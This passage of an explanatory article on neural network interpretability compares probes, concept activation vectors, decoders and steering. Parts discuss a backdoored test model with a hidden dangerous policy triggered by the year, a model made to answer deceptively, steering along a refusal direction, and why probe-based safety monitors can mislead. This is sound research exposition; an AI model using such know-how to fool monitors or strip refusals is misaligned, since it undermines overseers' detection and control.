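# Descriptive and causally usable concept bases in neural network explanations

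## Concepts inside a network, and what a decoder adds

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of calculations. Each stage produces a list of unlabeled numbers, often thousands long. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One common approach is to translate them into concepts that people already have, such as whether the photograph contains stripes, whether the sentence is about France, or whether a chatbot's user seems to be a child.

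Some of these translations only convert the network's internal numbers into a list of concepts. Others also have a decoder, which converts a list of concepts back into the kind of numbers the network uses. A person can then change the list, decode it, and see what the network does next.

The distinction matters for safety claims. A developer may report that a detector finds no sign of deception inside a model, or that turning down a deception concept makes the model's answers more honest. These two reports rest on different evidence. What can we conclude about a model's safety from a translation that only describes, and what more can we conclude from one that also allows editing?

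### Activations and the two halves of a network

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. The numbers that a layer computes for one input form a vector called the layer's activation. Language models split text into tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and compute a separate activation for every token at every layer.

A network f can be split at any layer into two parts, which *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes as f(x) = g(h(x)). The first part, h, maps the input x to the activation a = h(x) at that layer, and the second, g, maps a to the output.

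In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activation that passes from layer to layer has a name of its own, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for updating it. Leaving out some rescaling, it reads:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention module moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at one token. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the activation at layer 30 is the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of thirty layers. Information added early therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

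For a language model, the split into h and g is exact only if a covers all the tokens at the chosen layer, because later layers can attend to any of them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example with two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the activation of either word from one review into the other, at an early layer, moved the model's answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

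### Concept scores and the way back

A concept basis describes an activation as amounts of concepts. In the simplest case, each concept has a direction, a vector with as many entries as the activation, and the concept's score is how far the activation extends along that direction. The encoder E maps an activation a to its scores, E(a) = (c₁, …, cₖ). The hypothesis that directions represent concepts well has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation rather than a law.

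The usual encoder for a single concept is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to distinguish activations with the concept from activations without it. Concept activation vectors, widely used with image models, come from such classifiers. A standard measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Barez and colleagues describe a test model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden dangerous policy when it gives 2024. A linear detector picked out the dangerous cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector is useful for flagging dangerous cases, but its AUROC doesn't show what the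 rest of the network does with the direction it detects.

A decoder D maps scores back to an activation. The experimenter encodes a into scores c = E(a), changes one of them to get c′, decodes c′, and runs the result through the second half of the network to obtain g(D(c′)). In the framework of Fel and colleagues, D is a table of concept directions, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its score. Decoding the unchanged scores recovers a only approximately, and they measured relative errors between 0.54 and 0.66 on a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50 for three ways of finding the table.

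The reconstruction error, a − D(E(a)), is the part of a that D does not rebuild. Feeding D(c′) into g both changes the concept and discards this error, so any change in the output has two possible causes. A common remedy is to add only the difference that the edit makes: a′ = a + D(c′) − D(c).

A decoder also helps to measure what a list of concepts leaves out. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a completeness score for this. To compute it, one finds the best map from concept scores to activations, runs the rebuilt activations through g, and measures the resulting accuracy. The score is this accuracy divided by the intact network's accuracy, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. The paper's example is a function that computes the exclusive-or of several random bits. The score is 1 if the list includes every bit, but falls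 to 0 if one is missing, because the remaining bits predict the output no better than chance.

Steering means either adding a direction v to an activation a while the network runs, a′ = a + αv, where α sets the strength, or fixing a concept score at a chosen value. Adding a direction is the edit described above with the smallest possible decoder, D(c) = cv. The direction is often a mean difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Researchers have built a refusal direction this way, and steering along it can strongly change how often a chat model refuses requests.

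Ablation removes a direction, a feature or a whole component from an activation to see how the output suffers. For a direction w, the formula is a′ = a − (a·w / ‖w‖²)w, which makes the activation's projection onto w zero. A drop in performance is evidence that the removed information mattered, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it didn't because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy elsewhere may have preserved the behaviour.

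### A network with two numbers inside

A very small network lets us check these tools against a known answer. Its input either contains a concept (z = 1) or does not (z = 0). Its one layer computes two numbers, both equal to z, so h(z) = (a₁, a₂) = (z, z). Its output is three times the first number, so g(a) = 3a₁.

A probe trained on a₂ alone is right every time and has an AUROC of 1. We then take an input with the concept and change one number at a time.

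| Edit, starting from z = 1 | Activation (a₁, a₂) | Probe on a₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | concept present | 3 |
| Set a₂ to 0 | (1, 0) | concept absent | 3 |
| Set a₁ to 0 | (0, 1) | concept present | 0 |

Changing a₁ moves the output by 3, while changing a₂ has no effect on it. In the last row, the probe still detects the concept, but the output is the one the network gives when the concept is absent. Someone monitoring the network through a₂ would make no errors until a₂ stopped matching a₁.

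A dictionary is a set of directions for rebuilding activations. Sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries with thousands of entries, but the one in this example has a single entry, (1, 1). Its encoder is E(a) = (a₁ + a₂)/2 and its decoder is D(c) = c·(1, 1). The dictionary reconstructs every activation the network can produce without error. Raising the score from 0 to 1 moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the output from 0 to 3, just as a real change of input would, so the dictionary works perfectly for editing. Yet half of what the decoder writes goes into a₂, which has no effect on the output, and a decoder that wrote (1, 0) would produce the same output. The mean difference in this network is also (1, 1), so the standard steering method gives the same direction. Only an experiment that varies a₁ and a₂ separately can show which of them the output depends on.

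### Readable, usable and used

A descriptive basis offers only E. It supports the claim that a concept is readable at a certain layer, as z is from a₂. A causally usable basis also has a decoder, and editing a concept's score through it changes the output in the way the concept's name predicts. Ideally, the edit has few side effects, meaning changes in outputs unrelated to the concept. A causally used concept is one that the network relies on when nobody is editing it, which is a stronger property than being usable for editing.

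A concept may be readable simply because it correlates with something else. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that depends only on an animal's colour, and a dataset in which 90 percent of the cats are white and 90 percent of the dogs are black. The concept "cat" will seem related to the classifier's output, although it has no effect on that output.

Large language models provide real examples. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both partners in 28 conversations about planning research. The partners' expertise ranged from high-school student to professor, but neither partner stated their level. Probes identified the partner's level best at layer 8 (0.79 accuracy, against 0.25 for chance) and did little better than chance by layer 40. Okamoto and Sarti then took two conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise and added the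 difference between their activations at a chosen layer. At layer 8, almost none of it reached the end of the network (an effect of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is full transmission). At layer 36, the effect was 0.86. This scale relies on a probe at the last layer, far past the depth where expertise is easy to read, so the model's output is more convincing evidence. Late edits replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, while edits at layer 8 replaced hardly any.

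A network can also use information that probes read poorly, so a low probe score does not prove that the information is unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes and used activation patching, which copies part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly from the image patches that held objects, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the same patches more than 90 percent of the time, but copying those activations changed nothing.

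A single probe can combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't, as the direction (1, 1) does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, a model they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped up to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Steering can also fail on concepts that a probe can read. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in a middle layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could read all five families of factual concepts tested, but steering had no effect. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) trace such failures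 to the computation after the edit.

A direction can be usable for editing even if the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network that shows how. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, which is always x. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it stays at 0 on every real input, though changing it would change the output. Suppose we copy the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, because the edit has activated the dormant unit.

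The authors concede that in such a small network the labels depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation would make (1, 1, 0) the direction that carries the signal. This argument is less plausible in a real model, where the units belong to separate components. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model should complete with the correct one of two names. Replacing the activation along one direction in an MLP layer cut the model's margin for the correct name by 46.7 percent, whereas replacing the layer's entire activation slightly increased it.

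Other researchers dispute that dormant pathways explain such results, and Tanyel and Ayvaz offer an account that does not need them. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the opposite way. In one of their examples, a learned direction moved the answer of a small Qwen model three times as far as swapping the complete activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding a larger one. A large effect from a learned edit is therefore partly a result of its training. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so it provides a baseline.

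### Three things called a decoder

The literature uses "decoder" for three devices that permit different experiments. D as defined above is a write-back decoder, which produces an activation that then passes through the rest of the original network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that starts from prose. One model describes an activation of Claude Opus 4.6 in words, and another turns the words back into an activation. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and added the resulting change in the decoder's output to the original activation, Claude switched the rhyme of a couplet about half the time.

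In a concept bottleneck model, a part called the label head computes the network's output from a layer of named concept scores. A person can correct a score and get a new answer, as Yeh and colleagues explain, and no activation needs rebuilding because the label head uses the scores directly. But this requires training a new model, and what one learns from editing it applies to that model, not to an existing network that does the same task.

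An answering decoder is a separate model that reads concept scores and predicts what the network will do. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that reduces each activation of Llama-3.1-8B to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model, which never sees the original activations, reads this list and answers questions such as whether Llama is assuming that its user is a woman. Its answers can be accurate, and an auditor can trace them to a handful of concepts. However, deleting a concept from the list changes only the second model's answer and not Llama's behavior, so the concept basis remains descriptive.

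## Reading concepts with probes and concept activation vectors

The simplest descriptive basis is a set of linear probes, one for each concept. To train one, a researcher needs inputs with labels, for example a thousand sentences of which half mention France. The researcher runs each sentence through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the activation a at one layer, often for the last token. The probe turns this activation into a probability that the concept is present:

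p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for each example with the concept and −log(1 − p) for each example without it.

An activation often has more entries than there are training examples. Some w will then separate almost any labelling of those examples, even a random one, so only the score on new examples is informative. A common method is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. The score is usually the accuracy or the AUROC. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how readable the concept is at each one.

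### Linking a probe to the output

Fitting a probe uses only h, the first half of the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method developed for image classifiers that also uses the second half, g.

Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. We collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. Thirty images of a concept can be enough. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped side. It is the probe's w, rescaled. (The vector that best separates two sets of activations need not be the direction in which activations move when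 stripes appear.) For each zebra image, we then compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activation starts to move along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g_zebra(a + εv) − g_zebra(a)] / ε = ∇g_zebra(a) · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one image network, the concept "dotted" failed this test, although it had scored high for zebras at one layer.

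They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photos without captions to see which had relied on the text. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores matched this pattern closely. In widely used networks, they found with TCAV that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks on gender.

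### What the derivative leaves out

S(x) is the slope of the class score at one point, and the TCAV score uses only the sign of that slope. TCAV never runs the network on a changed activation, so a concept can get a high score even if removing it would barely change the output. Suppose the two-number network from before instead outputs 3a₁ + 0.001a₂. The slope along a₂ is 0.001 for every input, so a₂ gets the maximum TCAV score of 1, as does a₁. But when a₁ and a₂ are both 1, setting a₂ to 0 only lowers the output from 3.001 to 3.

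A slope may also not hold for larger changes. If a class score equals a₁ − a₁², its slope at a₁ = 0 is positive, but moving a₁ from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 0 to −2. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) make the same objection to explanations based on pixel gradients in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. These gradients indicate causes only in the small region where the network is roughly linear.

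A concept vector can also be mislabelled. The classifier described earlier depends only on colour, and its dataset has mostly white cats and mostly black dogs. If the chosen layer keeps colour and discards shape, the best available probe for "cat" detects white fur and is right 90 percent of the time. If the class score also rises with whiteness, its slope along this "cat" vector is positive for every image, so "cat" gets a TCAV score of 1. The slope is correct, but the vector represents colour. Retraining with new random images would not reveal the mistake, because the probe would learn colour again each time.

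### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed to measure the effect of changing the concept itself. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier f applied to an image I, they define

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The expression do(C = 1) means making the concept present while leaving everything else in the image unchanged. This differs from averaging over the images that contain the concept, because those images may also differ in other ways. In the animal example, we would replace each white cat with a white dog and each black cat with a black dog. The output would stay the same, so the effect of "cat" is 0.

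Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on drawings of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and they varied how strongly colour correlated with class. Because they drew the images themselves, they could recolour each bar and compute the true effect of colour on the network's output. The table also gives the simple difference in average output between red and green bars.

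| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference in average output | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect is a change in the output and the TCAV score is a share of images, so a gap between 0.58 and 1.00 is not an error in itself. The first row is more damaging to TCAV, because the network did not use colour at all and colour still had a score of 0.76. In another test, 90 percent of horizontal bars and 10 percent of vertical bars were red. The network again did not use colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

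Pairs of images that differ only in the concept are hard to obtain. Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but changing a doctor's gender in a photo while preserving the clothes and pose is much harder. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to produce such pairs. When they pasted an object into photos of bathrooms and showers, one version of this method estimated an effect of 0.65, where the true value was 0.69. However, the generative model learns from the same skewed data as the classifier, so it may add cars whenever someone uses it to add bicycles. Ordinary photos usually provide no true value to check the estimate against. The definition also assumes that a concept can change alone, which fails if two concepts exclude each other.

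Even a perfect measurement of this kind is only about the input. In the original two-number network, it would show that the concept matters but not which of the two numbers carries the effect.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Most current work on language models uses plain probes and reports their accuracy. High accuracy can be uninformative about the model because the probe may have learned the task by itself, may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, or may find information that later layers ignore.

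Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes that learn too much by themselves. Their probes read activations of ELMo, an early language model, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

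| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also learn almost any table of random tags, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have done well on the first layer partly because words are easier to identify from it.

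Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74 percent accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. A random tag is a function of the word's identity, which the activation contains, so part of the answer comes from the activation. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random representations and favouring probes that reach their accuracy with little complexity.

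### When the probe detects a confound

A simple and selective probe can still detect the wrong property. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave 750 questions to the model Qwen3-14B, divided equally among deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive questions ask for the best explanation of an observation). Linear probes at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent cross-validated accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset, with its own style and vocabulary. The reasoning labels therefore grouped the questions exactly as the dataset labels did, and a probe trained to identify the dataset was also 100 percent accurate.

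The researchers then used regression to subtract everything in the activations that could be predicted linearly from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, with chance at 33.3. They conclude that the probes had detected only the format. The regression can't establish this, because each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so subtracting what the dataset predicts would also remove any linear trace of reasoning type. Their steering test is better evidence for the conclusion. Pushing activations from one type towards another did not do significantly better than pushing them in 20 random directions (p = 0.286), though a null result from so few comparisons is weak support. A cleaner design would draw several types of reasoning from the same dataset.

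Researchers who suspect a particular confound can build a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, with average AUROC margins of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position can't explain these margins, although another confound might.

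Testing a probe on a new dataset is a less targeted precaution, and the result depends on how much that dataset differs from the training data. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of grammaticality probes was related to how similar the datasets were in sentence length and vocabulary. Good performance on a second dataset may therefore reflect shared wording.

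### When later layers ignore the information

The expertise probes of Okamoto and Sarti worked best at a depth where edits barely affected the output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar gap between what a probe reads and what drives the output within a single layer's computation. They broke Gemma-2-2B's processing into sparse features and traced which ones contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the next tokens. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token in every case but left the probe's score at 101.8.

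This separation is partly due to the selection, since the researchers chose features that belonged to only one group. Removing the features common to both groups lowered the probe's score to 36.5 and changed 38 percent of the next tokens, so the two computations overlap. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a harassment report quotes an insult and then continues "The platform...". The next word may well be "removed" however the model represents the insult, and the toxicity could still affect a later sentence.

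Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared readability with a measure of dependence during training. For 12 linguistic concepts in two Pythia models, they calculated how much of the gradient of the training loss lay along the probe's directions, relative to random directions and to a control task. For parts of speech in the larger model, this share peaked early and then declined, while the probe's selectivity rose and levelled off, so the probe alone would not have revealed the decline. The share stayed above the control level, so the loss remained sensitive to the concept. Like TCAV, this measure relies on gradients. Amnesic probing tests dependence more directly by ablating the probe's direction.

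### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour

If probes captured knowledge that models use, then the more grammar a probe can read from a model's activations, the fewer grammatical mistakes the model should make. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 openly available language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They probed for the dependency tree of a sentence, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. One of their three probes, the structural probe, is a linear map trained so that the squared distance between two words' mapped activations matches the number of links between them in the tree. Its score is the share of correct links it recovers. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. A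 model is right if it gives that one the higher probability.

Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score explained about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted R² = 0.049). A model with a 10-point higher probe score was on average 1.3 points better at BLiMP, a difference compatible with chance (p = 0.117). A second probe gave nearly the same result, and the third showed no relationship. Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, anaphor agreement (matching words like "herself" to the person they refer to), had a significant link with any of the syntax probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe trained on word meanings predicted performance on irregular word forms.

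Thirty-two models are a small sample, and the data don't exclude a weak relationship. The researchers therefore also looked within each model. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, either the probe or the model succeeded while the other failed in 40 to 60 percent of cases, about as often as two independent coin flips would differ. Only 8 of the 67 sets had five or more models with significantly better probe scores on the pairs they judged correctly.

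The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show that the models ignore the trees that probes find. The models may use syntax in a form that these probes miss. Either way, a syntax probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a model handles grammar.

### What a good probe establishes

If a simple probe does well on new examples, scores clearly higher on the concept than on its control task, and keeps its score after the researcher balances the likely confounds, then the layer contains information about the concept, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it from inputs like those in the test. The weighted sum matters because we learn little from the information's presence alone. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

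Barez and colleagues consider such results suitable for comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information, and choosing hypotheses to test by intervention. They advise against concluding from a low score that the information is absent, and against judging a model's safety from probes alone. Even when a monitor only has to flag dangerous cases, its test score is a reliable guide only if those cases resemble the ones in the test. For example, the "cat" probe that detects white fur is right 90 percent of the time on its own dataset, but it would be right 10 percent of the time if 90 percent of the cats were black and 90 percent of the dogs white.

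## Why the best detector may not be the best direction to push

Adding a probe's weight vector w to a model's activations often steers the model poorly, even when the probe detects the right concept. This is because w is trained to tell two classes of activations apart, while steering needs a direction that makes an activation without the concept resemble one with it. These directions can be quite different.

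### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the difference for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal s together with the heartbeat d, so that x₁ = s + d, and a second electrode picks up only the heartbeat, so that x₂ = d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second electrode gets a weight of the same size as the first even though none of the signal reaches it, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal might operate in the wrong place.

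Haufe and colleagues call weights such as (1, −1) a filter. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel, here (1, 0). In a neural network, the probe's w is a filter, and the pattern of a concept that is either present or absent is the mean difference, Δμ. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which applies these ideas to image networks, uses "decoding direction" for the filter and "encoding direction" for the pattern. These names can be confusing because the decoding direction corresponds to the encoder E and the encoding direction to the decoder D.

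To derive the best probe, let Σ be the within-class covariance. This matrix records how much each entry of the activation varies among examples of the same class, and how the entries vary together. Under a probe w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The separation between the classes is therefore

d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same Σ, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the best probe is the one with the largest d′. Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the ratio into u·(Σ^(−1/2)Δμ) / ‖u‖, which is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. This gives

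w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Under these assumptions, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, approaches the same direction with enough data. Multiplying that direction by Σ cancels the inverse and gives the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that, for any linear probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix of the activations times w. Each entry of this product is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score.

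The filter and pattern agree for every concept only if activations vary equally in all directions. Unequal scales can make them differ even when the entries of the activation are uncorrelated. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) simulates activations with two entries, where only the first contains the concept, and multiplies that entry by 1,000. Logistic regression's weight on that entry shrinks in proportion, so the concept activation vector (the filter) turns away from the direction in which the concept changes the activation (the pattern).

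### An irrelevant entry that helps the probe

Suppose an activation has two entries, each with a variance of 1 within a class and a correlation of 0.9 between them. On average the classes differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second:

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], Δμ = (1, 0)

A probe weighted by the mean difference uses only the first entry and has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of about 0.76. The best probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ ≈ (5.26, −4.74), with a d′ of 2.29 and an AUROC of about 0.95. Like the second electrode, the second entry predicts most of the random variation in the first, so subtracting it removes that noise. Multiplying (5.26, −4.74) by Σ gives back the mean difference, (1, 0).

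Pushing along this probe until the first entry rises by 1 lowers the second by 0.9. Real activations rarely look like the result, because within a class the two entries rise and fall together, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Adding the mean difference changes this gap by 2.2 standard deviations, while adding (1, −0.9) changes it by 4.2.

Which direction steers better depends on g, the rest of the network, so we can't determine it from the statistics of the activations alone. If the output is a₁ + a₂, a push of length 1 along the mean difference, (1, 0), raises it by 1, while a push of the same length along the probe, (0.74, −0.67), raises it by only 0.07. But if the output is a₁ − a₂, the push along the probe raises it by 1.41, and the push along the mean difference raises it by only 1.

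The same mismatch affects TCAV, whose concept vectors are filters. Suppose a class score rises with the second entry and doesn't depend on the first. Its slope along the probe is negative for every input, so the concept gets a TCAV score of 0, as if the concept counted against the class. The slope along the mean difference is zero, which is correct because the concept doesn't change the second entry.

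### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions between these two extremes in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their family of directions has one parameter, λ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ and w_λ approaches the mean difference. In practice λ must be positive, because an activation has thousands of entries and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than entries has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-entry example τ is 1, and w_λ changes with λ as follows.

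| λ | Direction, with the first entry scaled to 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best probe) | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 |
| Very large (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

They studied two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they applied the probe to true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They measured steering by how much it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they applied the probe to restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. To test steering, they gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible".

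Pushing harder along almost any direction increases its effect, so a fair comparison has to fix the size of the disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker measured the disturbance on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. They compared the directions' steering effects at the strengths where each direction's average reached the same small budget. This budget controls only the disturbance to neutral text, so two directions that match there may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

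For both concepts in all three models, detection worked best at λ between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ. The mean difference was a much weaker detector, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The weakest, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, was barely better than guessing but steered the model well. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

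The loss varies more in size than in sign. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The original runs used different texts for the probe than for the steering prompts, but a control run matched the two.

| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
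| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness, the result is clearest in the original runs, where the best probe moved the answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. Most of this gap follows from assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference has an effect. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the probe end and the mean difference it was 0.25 to 0.46, and the probe could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard within the budget. This calculation correctly identified the best steering directions for both concepts in all three models, but it underestimated their strength for Gemma.

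Gemma's 130 percent in the matched run is an exception to the pattern, but not a robust one. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of the mean difference to about a third of its previous size. That effect is the ratio's denominator, and the ratio rose mainly because it shrank.

In the original sentiment runs, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24. The gap between detecting and steering looked smaller in these runs. The best probe, which lay at 3τ for two of the models, steered about as well as the mean difference (99 to 111 percent), and directions between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better than the mean difference. With matched texts, the direction at τ steered much less well, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in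 Qwen. The finding that a good detector and a good steering direction differ is therefore more reliable than any particular recipe for the best steering direction.

### Moving directions between models

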